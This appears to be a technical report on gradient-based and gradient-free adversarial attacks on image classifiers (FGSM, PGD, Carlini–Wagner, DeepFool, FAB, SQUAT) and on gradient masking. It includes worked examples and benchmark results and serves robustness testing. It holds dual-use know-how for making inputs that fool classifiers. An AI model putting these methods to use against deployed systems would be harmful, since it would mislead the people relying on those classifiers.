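# Gradient-free adversarial attacks when the training loss is unknown

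## Classifiers, losses and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (Bouchet and Vidal, 2025) gives a typical example. ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, correctly labels a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 88% confidence. After a change of at most 0.01 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, it labels the photograph a crane with nearly 100% confidence, although the two pictures look identical.

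An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding an input that fools a model. People also use attacks to test how robust a model is. The best-known attacks compute the gradient of a loss function, often the one used to train the model, and move the input along it. But a tester may not know the training loss, and may have only the model's answers to work with. Gradient-free attacks don't need an exactly computed gradient.

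### From input to label

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (the pixel values, for an image), and returns one of K classes. A neural network first computes K raw values, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function then turns them into probabilities p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j), which are positive and add up to one. The label is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability. "Scores" can mean either the logits or the probabilities.

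A chain of layers, each with its own weights, maps the input to the logits. Write θ for all the weights together. Training usually chooses the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(x, y; θ) over the training data, where y is the correct label of x and ℓ is the training loss (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*). For classifiers, ℓ is commonly the cross-entropy, −log p_y, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on the correct class and grows without limit as that probability shrinks towards zero.

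Training uses the loss to adjust the weights, but the finished model does not need it. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) calls a finished model "frozen": its architecture and weights stay fixed, and computing a label takes only x and θ. Evaluating the loss on a new input would also require the correct label, which is what the user wants from the model. The weights do not record which loss produced them. If two training runs with different losses ended at the same weights, the two classifiers would be the same function and have the same adversarial examples. An unknown training loss is therefore an obstacle only to attacks that use that loss to guide their search.

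Training differentiates the loss with respect to θ while x stays fixed. A gradient-based attack holds θ fixed and differentiates a chosen function with respect to x. Both use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input. The attack computes the input gradient, which has one entry per input value. Each entry is the rate at which the chosen function increases with that value.

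The attacker chooses the function that an attack optimises, here called the attack objective. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, observe that this function can be the training loss or something else, and Chen and Liu give it a separate symbol to distinguish it from the training loss. An attacker who has the Jacobian, the K-by-d table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, doesn't need the training loss to compute the gradient of an attack objective h that depends on the outputs. The attacker can compute it by multiplying the transposed Jacobian by the gradient of h with respect to the outputs.

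One natural objective is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x).

The model is right while the margin is positive and wrong once it falls below zero.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses one standard definition of an adversarial perturbation, which is the smallest change δ to an input x, measured by ‖δ‖, that makes the classifier give x + δ a different label from x. The changed input x + δ must still be valid (for images, every value must be between 0 and 1). The other definition sets a perturbation budget ε and accepts any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes the model wrong. If the model classifies x correctly and δ is too small to alter what the picture shows, the model is wrong on x + δ exactly when it gives x + δ a different label from x.

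Wang and colleagues treat the smallest-change version as a special case, and they have good reason to want the looser one. Attackers have produced malicious PDF files that a learned detector passes as harmless, even though these files are not the closest possible variants of the originals. But the smallest change is more informative, because it shows whether an attack can succeed at each budget. FAB, a gradient-based attack that steps towards the model's decision boundary, has this advantage. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that one run gives the result at every ε, whereas a budget-based attack has to start again for each.

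Finding the true minimum is NP-hard for non-trivial networks, so every practical attack on large models is a heuristic and may miss it. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Any particular attack gives only an upper bound on its true value, because a stronger attack could cause more misclassifications.

The size of δ depends on the norm. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Athalye and colleagues tested most defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at an l∞ budget of 0.031, which is 8 steps on a 256-step brightness scale. Each photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/256 gives an l2 length of √3, and so does changing just three values from 0 to 1. The l∞ budget allows the faint change across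 the whole image but not the three large changes, whereas an l2 budget of √3 allows both.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

Take a model with two input values and two classes whose margin for class 1 is

m(x) = 3x₁ − x₂.

The logits might be 3x₁ − x₂ for class 1 and 0 for class 2. At the input (1, 0) the margin is 3, and softmax gives class 1 a probability of about 0.95. A change δ = (δ₁, δ₂) adds 3δ₁ − δ₂ to the margin, so if class 1 is correct, the attacker needs this amount to reach −3.

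Under the l∞ norm, each value may move by up to t. Lowering x₁ by t and raising x₂ by t reduces the margin the most, by 3t + t = 4t. Setting 4t = 3 gives t = 3/4. The new point is (1/4, 3/4), where the margin is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0.

Under the l2 norm, the shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, and so parallel to the weight vector w = (3, −1). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the change as δ = −m(x) w / ‖w‖², which here is −(3/10)(3, −1) = (−0.9, 0.3). The new point is (0.1, 0.3), where the margin is again zero, and the length of the change is 3/√10, about 0.95.

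Both answers equal the margin divided by a norm of the weights. For l2 the divisor is their Euclidean length, √10, and for l∞ it is the sum of their absolute values, 4. Each solution is best only in its own norm. The l∞ solution has an l2 length of about 1.06, and the l2 solution changes one value by 0.9.

With an l∞ budget of 0.5, the lowest reachable margin is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1, so no adversarial example exists within the budget. With a budget of 0.8, the lowest margin is −0.2, and the model errs. At exactly 3/4 the two classes tie, so an attack has to go slightly further. DeepFool multiplies its final change by 1.02 for this reason, which here would lower the margin to −0.06.

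Many deep networks are piecewise linear, including ReLU networks, whose layers replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) describes how the input space of such a network divides into linear regions. On each region the network is exactly f(z) = Vz + a, and anyone with the weights can compute the matrix V and vector a with little more computation than one ordinary pass through the network. The arithmetic above applies within a region as long as the solution stays inside it, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network.

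### Unknown loss, missing gradient, hidden weights

The solution above used the weights 3 and −1 but no loss. An attacker can lack the training loss, the gradient or the weights, and lacking one doesn't imply lacking another.

An attacker who downloads a model's weights can compute exact derivatives of every logit without knowing how the model was trained. Any attack objective built from the logits can replace the unknown training loss.

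An attacker can also lack a useful gradient despite knowing all the model's weights. A decision tree has no useful derivatives because its output jumps from one value to another. Athalye and colleagues describe defences that put a non-differentiable step, such as a filter that cleans the image, in front of an ordinary network, which can prevent an attacker from backpropagating through the whole system.

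Weights can be hidden while derivatives remain available. Bouchet and Vidal consider networks that a supplier compiles to run faster and delivers as a file. The user can't read the architecture or the weights, but the software may still backpropagate on request.

An attacker can know the loss and still be unable to compute its gradient. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, worked out from public documentation that a classifier they had trained on a commercial service was a multinomial logistic regression, a model that people normally fit by minimising cross-entropy. The service did not disclose the weights, so they could not compute the gradient from the formula for the loss.

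Such an attacker can send queries, each consisting of one input and the answer that comes back. If the two-input model returns its logits, querying (1, 0), (1.1, 0) and (1, 0.1) gives margins of 3, 3.3 and 2.9, and dividing the changes in margin by the 0.1 change in input gives the weights 3 and −1. If the model returns only labels, all three answers are "class 1", so the attacker learns much less.

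### Gradient masking

A gradient may also exist but be useless to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients, and they showed why it is a poor defence. They tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of another network. It stopped a one-step gradient attack applied directly to the defended model. They then trained a substitute model on the labels that the defended model returned, and made adversarial examples on the substitute. Those examples also fooled the defended model, so distillation had hidden the directions to adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves.

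Later papers broadened the term. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a critique of a robustness score called CLEVER, includes gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrongly directed, whether or not the defender intended it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) emphasizes direction, applying the term when the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction to the nearest adversarial examples. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applies it when the attack estimates the gradient incorrectly, and reports models trained on voting data whose gradients were computed as zero because of the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

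Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes gradient masking inevitable. These defences may use operations that break the derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined from one 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients.

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist near the input. The second condition excludes truly robust models, on which gradient attacks also fail.

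### What "black-box" and "gradient-free" mean

"Black-box" has no settled meaning. Papernot and colleagues used it to mean that the attacker sees only labels. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that their assumptions varied widely. Some allowed no queries, some gave the attacker only labels or the scores of a few top classes, and others gave the full list of scores. Bouchet and Vidal note that some authors would call their compiled network a black box and others a grey one.

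The definition of "white-box" varies too. Athalye and colleagues use it to mean access to the architecture, the weights and the defence. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also requires knowledge of the training data, so it classes an attacker who knows the weights but not the data as grey-box.

The term "gradient-free" is worse because its meanings conflict. Suya and colleagues exclude any attack that estimates a gradient from queries. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, include those attacks and say that gradient-free methods require only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein's 2018 paper has "gradient-free" in its title, but its attack requires the model's complete weights.

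In this report, a gradient-free attack is any attack that does not descend an exactly computed gradient. It may estimate a gradient from outputs, search by trial, or solve equations built from the weights. An output-only attack is a gradient-free attack in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The table lists what the attacker has access to instead of using the term "black-box".

| Attacker's position | Training loss | Weights | Exact derivatives | Scores | Labels | Attacks this allows |
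|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gradient steps on the training loss, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM); everything below |
| Published weights, undocumented training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gradient steps on a chosen objective; steps to the boundary (DeepFool, FAB); equations built from the weights |
| Known weights, broken or masked gradient | Either | Yes | Missing or useless | Yes | Yes | A differentiable stand-in for the broken part; equations built from the weights, if the model is linear in pieces; output-only attacks |
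| Compiled file that can backpropagate | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gradient steps on a chosen objective; steps to the boundary; output-only attacks |
| Service that returns scores | Either | No | No | Yes | Yes | Gradient estimation; search by trial; substitute models |
| Service that returns labels | Either | No | No | No | Yes | Search along the decision boundary; gradient estimation at the boundary; substitute models |
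| No queries | Either | No | No | No | No | Adversarial examples made on another model, in the hope that they transfer |

An attacker higher up the table can always discard information and use a method from a row that assumes less. More information doesn't guarantee a better attack, though, because someone must first work out how to use it. Suya and colleagues studied services that return a score for the top class only, a setting for which they found just one purpose-built attack. They adapted a strong score-based attack to this setting and allowed 100,000 queries. Their version clearly beat the existing attack but still mostly lost to one that uses only the label.

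## Where a loss enters gradient-based attacks

Gradient-based attacks vary in how much they depend on a loss. The fast gradient sign method increases the training loss, the Carlini–Wagner attack replaces that loss with another function, and DeepFool and FAB use no loss.

### One step up the training loss

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They write J(θ, x, y) for "the cost used to train the neural network" and change the input once:

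x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The attacker raises each input value by ε where the loss gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. The attacker then clips the result to the valid pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. The attack takes one backward pass through the network. To target a chosen wrong class t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct label and changes the input to reduce that loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents this variant alongside the original attack.

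The sign function comes from the l∞ budget. A small change δ to x raises the loss by roughly g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the input gradient. The budget limits each δᵢ to size ε, so each term is largest when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), however small gᵢ is. These small contributions add up in high dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear function of n inputs, with weights of average size a, can change by εan, which is about 95a for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values and a budget of 0.031.

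With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM raised the error of a one-layer softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. It also raised a logistic regression's error at telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Logistic regression is a special case because its margin is linear, so FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly. The sign of its gradient is the sign of the weights, reversed for one of the two classes, so an attacker who can read the weights doesn't need the training loss, even though it appears in FGSM's formula.

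### Repeated steps and random starts

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computes it, and a full step of ε may go well beyond that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. For an l∞ budget it works like this:

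1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original input x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every value by a small amount a in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project back into the budget by clipping each value to within ε of its original, and then to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points, and keep any input that the model misclassifies.

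Without the random start, projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic iterative method (BIM). The word "descent" is confusing because the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were very similar. The team conjectured that no attacker using only gradients of the loss would find much higher values than PGD does. These results are evidence about how high the loss can go, but they don't show whether another objective would cause more errors.

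Some papers describe PGD and its relatives as "SGD-based". *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022), for example, lists stochastic gradient descent as the optimiser of BIM, PGD, JSMA and DeepFool. In training, "stochastic" means that each step uses a random batch of the training data, so the gradient only estimates the average over all the data. An attack on a single input has no batches to draw, so its gradient is exact unless the model itself is random. PGD's only randomness is its starting point. "SGD-based attack" therefore usually means repeated gradient steps on the input, not that the attacker repeats the model's training or needs its training loss.

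### Putting another function in place of the loss

An attack older than FGSM, by Szegedy and colleagues, minimises a sum of two terms, the size of the change and a loss for the desired wrong class. A weight c sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept this structure but treated the loss as something for the attacker to choose. They compared seven candidates, including cross-entropy, and found that the choice could change an attack's success dramatically. The function that people now associate with their attack is a difference of logits. In its untargeted l2 form, the attack minimises

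‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0),

where m is the margin. The second term falls as the input approaches the decision boundary and stays at zero once the model errs. The attacker can also require the margin to fall to some −κ, which gives adversarial examples that the model misclassifies with more confidence.

For the model m(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ and the starting point (1, 0), the minimum for small c is at δ = −(c/2)(3, −1), which leaves a margin of 3 − 5c. With c = 0.4, the attack stops short of the boundary, at a margin of 1. When c is at least 0.6, it reaches the boundary with the same smallest change as before, (−0.9, 0.3). An attacker doesn't know the right c in advance, so they run the attack repeatedly with different values, which is slow.

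Two other parts of the attack are unrelated to the loss. A change of variables keeps every pixel within its valid range throughout the search, and the optimiser is Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts its step sizes. Carlini and Wagner's attacks found adversarial examples for every image on networks protected by defensive distillation, where earlier attacks had succeeded 0.5% of the time.

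### Working from the Jacobian

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), uses neither the training loss nor the training data. It assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and the weights. In the paper's classification, an attacker who also knows the training data and the loss is a stronger one.

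The weights are enough to compute the Jacobian. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, write it as a product:

J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

Each W is the weight matrix of one layer, and each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of that layer's activation functions at the current input. In a ReLU layer every slope is 0 or 1.

JSMA uses the Jacobian to give each input value a score, called its saliency. In the version that Sheatsley and colleagues use, the score is zero if the correct class's derivative with respect to that value has the same sign as the sum of the other classes' derivatives. Otherwise, the score is the size of the correct class's derivative multiplied by that sum. The attack changes the value with the largest score, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. On the two-class model, with probabilities as the outputs,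 x₁'s score is nine times x₂'s, so JSMA lowers x₁ first.

Changing a few values by a lot suits a budget that limits the number of altered pixels. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues could turn digits into any chosen wrong class 97.1% of the time while altering 4.02% of the input values on average. They call their approach much more powerful than earlier gradient methods, and it does give the attacker more freedom, because the Jacobian shows how each class responds separately. But a loss gradient is a weighted combination of the Jacobian's rows, so both approaches use the same information about the model. A full Jacobian also takes more computation as the number of classes grows, whereas the gradient of a single loss needs only one backward pass.

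### Stepping to the nearest estimated boundary

DeepFool asks how far away the decision boundary is. Let y be the class that the model assigns to the original input. At the current point the attack takes each rival class k and computes the logit difference f_k − f_y and its gradient w_k. If the logits were linear, the l2 distance to the boundary with class k would be

|f_k − f_y| / ‖w_k‖.

The attack selects the class whose estimated boundary is closest, moves straight to that boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. It doesn't need a loss, and it doesn't need the correct label because it uses the model's first prediction as y.

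Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that, with two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. It is also a form of gradient descent in which the geometry sets the step size. DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest change, but in their tests it found much smaller changes than FGSM. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.19% of the image's l2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM. Measuring in l2 favours DeepFool somewhat, because FGSM spreads its change over every pixel to suit the l∞ norm. FGSM was about ten times faster.

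DeepFool has a weakness when it takes several steps. Each step is the shortest path from the current point, but several such steps in a row need not end near the original input. FAB, the attack by Croce and Hein, corrects for this. Each iteration, starting from the current point x⁽ⁱ⁾, has five parts:

1. **Linearise.** Estimate the boundary with each rival class, as in DeepFool, and select the nearest. For l2 and l∞ the divisor is the same norm as in the two-input model solved by hand, and for l1 it is the gradient's largest absolute entry.
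2. **Project.** Find the nearest point on that estimated boundary within the valid range of inputs. Do this once from the current point, giving a move δ⁽ⁱ⁾, and once from the original input x, giving a move δₒ.
3. **Bias towards the original.** Set α = ‖δ⁽ⁱ⁾‖ / (‖δ⁽ⁱ⁾‖ + ‖δₒ‖), but no higher than a cap, which is 0.1 on small images. The projection from the original input gets the weight α.
4. **Extrapolate.** Lengthen both moves by a factor η, typically 1.05, to get across the boundary: x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α)(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + ηδ⁽ⁱ⁾) + α(x + ηδₒ). Then clip to the valid range.
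5. **Step backward.** If the model misclassifies the new point, save it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. Then go a tenth of the way back towards x and continue from there.

The weight α is small when the current point is near the boundary, because the linear estimate is reliable only around that point and giving the distant original a large weight could make it inaccurate. The projection in part 2 is also more exact than DeepFool's. DeepFool ignores the valid range when projecting and clips afterwards, so its result may fall short of the boundary.

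After the last iteration, a final search looks for the boundary on the straight line between x and the best adversarial example. Each of its three steps computes where the logit difference would be zero if it changed linearly along the line, checks the label at that point and narrows the interval. The printed formula for this point has a sign error in its denominator, which adds the logit difference at the original input instead of subtracting it, as linear interpolation requires.

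On the two-class model under l2, the first projection gives the change (−0.9, 0.3). Extrapolation lengthens it to (−0.945, 0.315), moving the input to (0.055, 0.315), where the margin is −0.15. The backward step then moves it to (0.1495, 0.2835), where the margin is 0.165 and the model classifies the input correctly again. If the attack stopped here, the final search would interpolate between the points with margins 3 and −0.15 and arrive at (0.1, 0.3), which is on the boundary.

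Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD on cross-entropy, with similar numbers of passes through the network for each attack. The table shows robust accuracy averaged over several models and budgets, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Images | Norm | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
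| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | l∞ | 46.1% | 45.5% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | l2 | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | l1 | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | l∞ | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | l2 | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | l1 | 40.6% | 38.1% |

FAB and PGD are nearly equal under l∞. FAB's large leads under l2 and l1 on the small images come partly from one MNIST model that masks its gradients, although FAB still had the best averages in most cases when that model is excluded. In its worst l∞ case on the small images, FAB left robust accuracy 17.1 points above the best attack's result, compared with 10.7 points in PGD's worst case. The biggest difference in FAB's favour was on a CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradients vanished numerically, where PGD left 90.2% robust accuracy and FAB left 0.3%.

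Some papers misclassify FAB. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022) lists it as a decision-based attack, meaning one that uses only the model's decisions, perhaps because its name includes "boundary" and many label-only attacks also search along the decision boundary. But FAB needs the logits and their derivatives at every iteration, so an attacker who receives only labels can't run it, and Croce and Hein present it as a white-box attack. Withstanding FAB therefore doesn't show that a defence can withstand a label-only attacker. Moitra and colleagues also wrongly list Auto-PGD, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, among the attacks that don't need input gradients.

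### Why different losses can give the same attack

With two classes, common training losses depend on the logits only through the margin. Write such a loss as ℓ(m). The chain rule gives its input gradient:

∇ₓ ℓ(m(x)) = ℓ′(m) ∇m(x).

Here ℓ′(m) is a single number, so it can rescale or reverse the gradient of the margin but can't otherwise change its direction. If the loss falls as the margin grows, ℓ′(m) is negative and the sign of the loss gradient is −sign(∇m(x)). FGSM therefore produces the same adversarial example for every such loss. So does PGD, given the same starting point and step size, because two runs that agree at one point take the same next step. The result also holds for l2 attacks that scale each gradient to a fixed length.

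The result is different when ℓ′(m) is zero or positive. The table shows the effect of one signed step with ε = 0.8 on the two-class model at (1, 0), where m = 3 and ∇m = (3, −1), ignoring any limits on the input values.

| Function to climb | ℓ′(3) | Input gradient | Signed step | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−m)) | −0.047 | (−0.142, 0.047) | x₁ down, x₂ up | −0.2 |
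| Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | (0, 0) | none | 3 |
| Squared loss, (1 − m)² | 4 | (12, −4) | x₁ up, x₂ down | 6.2 |
| Negative margin, −m | −1 | (−3, 1) | x₁ down, x₂ up | −0.2 |

Cross-entropy has a small derivative when the model is already confident in the correct class, but an attack that uses only the derivative's sign still gets a direction. The hinge loss is zero for any margin above 1, so its derivative is also zero and gives the attacker no direction.

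Squared loss is worse because it penalises any distance from a margin of 1, including a margin that is too large. At a margin of m = 3, increasing the loss makes the model more confident in the right answer. Better optimisation wouldn't help, because the loss is 4 at the original input and only 1.44 at the adversarial example, where the margin is −0.2. If input values must stay between 0 and 1, the original input has the highest training loss within the perturbation budget.

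Increasing the squared loss used in training therefore fails as an attack on this model, while lowering the margin succeeds and requires no knowledge of the training. An unknown training loss does not by itself rule out gradient attacks, and following a known one can be a mistake. Training still affects the attack through the weights, which determine ∇m. If ∇m is zero or points the wrong way, no choice of ℓ can fix it.

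### More than two classes

With more classes, different losses can point in different directions. The gradient of cross-entropy becomes

∇ₓ(−log p_y) = −Σ over k ≠ y of p_k ∇(f_y − f_k).

It pushes towards every rival class at once, each weighted by its probability. The margin pushes only towards the rival with the largest logit.

Suppose the example model has a third class with logit 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 2.1, and again ignore limits on the input values. At (1, 0) the logits are 3, 0 and −0.1, so the correct class leads the second class by 3 and the third by 3.1. Raising x₂ narrows the lead over the second class but widens the lead over the third. The cross-entropy gradient is about (−0.18, −0.04), so a signed step up the loss lowers both x₁ and x₂. With ε = 0.8, the correct class still leads the second class by 1.4 and the third by 0.7. A signed step of the same size down the margin lowers x₁ but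 raises x₂, which puts the second class ahead of the correct class by 0.2.

More steps from the same start don't make the cross-entropy attack succeed in this example. As both inputs fall, the third class gains probability, which strengthens the gradient in the same direction until the search stops at a corner of the budget where the model is still right. Random starts help, because with small steps about three in eight starting points within the budget lead to the corner where the model is wrong.

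Lowering the margin is not always better. If the third class's logit is raised by 0.2, that class becomes the largest rival, with a gap of 2.9 against 3 for the second class. The attack on the margin then targets the third class and fails within the same budget. DeepFool and FAB would divide each gap by the summed size of its gradient entries, which gives distances of 2.9/3 ≈ 0.97 for the third class and 3/4 = 0.75 for the second. They would therefore target the second class, which is reachable within the budget. Computing these distances requires the gradient for every rival, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Croce and Hein therefore also offer a version of FAB that targets one likely rival at a time and requires only the gradient of a single logit difference.

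### Attacks as combinations of parts

An attacker can replace the loss in an attack and keep the rest. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) shows this by replacing an arbitrary function of the input with its linear approximation. If the attacker fixes an l∞ budget and lowers the approximation as far as possible, the result is a signed step. FGSM is the same step applied to the training loss, but it raises the loss instead of lowering it. If the attacker instead finds the smallest change that brings the approximated margin to zero, the result is a single DeepFool step. For the same function and norm, the fixed-budget and smallest-change solutions point in the same direction and differ only in length.

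Sheatsley and colleagues extend the idea by dividing attacks into two layers. The "surface" is the information that guides the attack at each point, and it consists of a loss, a saliency map that combines the rows of the Jacobian, and a norm. The "traveler" is the procedure that moves the input, and it consists of an optimiser, an optional random start and an optional change of variables. Combining four losses, three saliency maps, three norms and four optimisers, with or without each optional component, gives 576 attacks, of which eight were already known.

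JSMA, DeepFool and FAB don't use a loss. To fit them into a scheme that treats the loss as one component of an attack, Sheatsley and colleagues add an "identity loss", which returns the logit of the correct class, and rely mainly on the saliency map. In the same scheme, PGD can use the Carlini–Wagner function instead of cross-entropy with no other change. Across seven datasets, they found that the best combination of components depended heavily on the data, the budget and whether the model had robust training, so there is no single best loss.

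### The smallest change subject to constraints

A loss or penalty stands in for the condition that the model should err. An attacker can also state this condition directly. For a chosen wrong class t, the problem is to

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to f_k(x + δ) ≤ f_t(x + δ) for every class k.

The inequalities require class t to have the largest output. The attacker minimises only the size of the change, and the training loss does not appear in the problem. If any wrong class is acceptable, the attacker can solve the problem for each one and keep the smallest change.

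Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, solve this problem with a standard method for constrained optimisation. Sequential quadratic programming replaces a hard problem with a series of easier ones, each with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Their attack, SQUAT, starts from a real image of class t and has two stages:

1. In the first stage, it linearises the inequalities around the current point and finds the nearest point to the original input that satisfies them. It moves part of the way there and repeats, about 2,000 times.
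2. In the second stage, typically a few tens of iterations, it also uses second derivatives, which describe how the outputs curve.

The first stage resembles FAB's projection of the original input, except that it respects all the estimated boundaries of class t at once. The two-class model has one inequality, 3 + 3δ₁ − δ₂ ≤ 0, which is already linear. The solution is δ = −λ(3, −1) with λ = 0.3, which is again (−0.9, 0.3). The Lagrange multiplier λ plays the same role as the weight c in the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the threshold was 0.6 because the objective had ‖δ‖² without the ½. The solver computes λ as part of the solution, so it avoids the trial-and-error search that the Carlini–Wagner attack needs to find c.

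Beuzeville and colleagues tested SQUAT on 500 MNIST images and three versions of one small network. One version was trained normally, and the other two were trained with methods that make the network more robust (DDN and TRADES). They compared SQUAT with FAB, Carlini–Wagner, DDN and ALMA. The DDN attack, which shares its name with the training method, adjusts the direction and size of the change separately. ALMA adapts its penalty weights during the search. The table gives the median l2 size of the changes, where smaller is better, and the approximate number of passes per image on the TRADES network.

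| Attack | Normal training | DDN training | TRADES training | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAT | 1.22 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| FAB | 1.29 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.28 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| DDN | 1.31 | 2.55 | 1.80 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| ALMA | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.44 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

SQUAT found the smallest changes on the normally trained network, by a narrow margin, and ALMA found the smallest on both robust networks with a fraction of the computation. Much of SQUAT's computation goes to second derivatives, since computing all of them takes roughly as many passes as the image has pixels. They may also add little on some models, because the logits of a ReLU network have zero second derivatives within each linear region. Curvature can help only if the constraints use a curved output, such as the softmax probabilities,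 or if the network has smooth activation functions.

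## How the wrong loss can make a model look robust

A gradient attack can fail on a fragile model because its objective is poorly suited to the model, and the simplest cause of such a failure is rounding. The tester then records a high robust accuracy and can't tell from that number that the attack was at fault.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is the gradient of the margin m multiplied by −1/(1 + e^m), which is almost exactly −e^(−m) when m is large. At a margin of 3, this factor is −0.047, and its size doesn't affect a signed step. At a margin of 110, it is about −1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the factor as zero. Every entry of the input gradient is then zero, and so is its sign. FGSM therefore returns the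 original image, and PGD stays at its starting point.

A model can reach such a margin without becoming more robust. Multiplying both logits of the two-input model by 110/3 raises the margin at (1, 0) from 3 to 110. This doesn't change the label of any input, so the l∞ distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is still 3/4. The old adversarial example still works with a budget of 0.8, and its margin is about −7.3, but a cross-entropy attack that starts at (1, 0) never moves towards it.

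Part of the gradient disappears much earlier. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the cross-entropy gradient as

(p_y − 1)∇f_y + Σ over k ≠ y of p_k ∇f_k.

Above a margin of about 17, single precision rounds p_y to exactly 1, so the first term becomes zero and the attack gets no more information about how to lower the correct class's logit. The terms for the other classes can stay nonzero until the margin reaches about 104. In the two-input model, the other logit is constant, so every term is zero above a margin of about 17.

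Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy against the original network and against versions with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. The division doesn't change the label the network gives any image. On the original network, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

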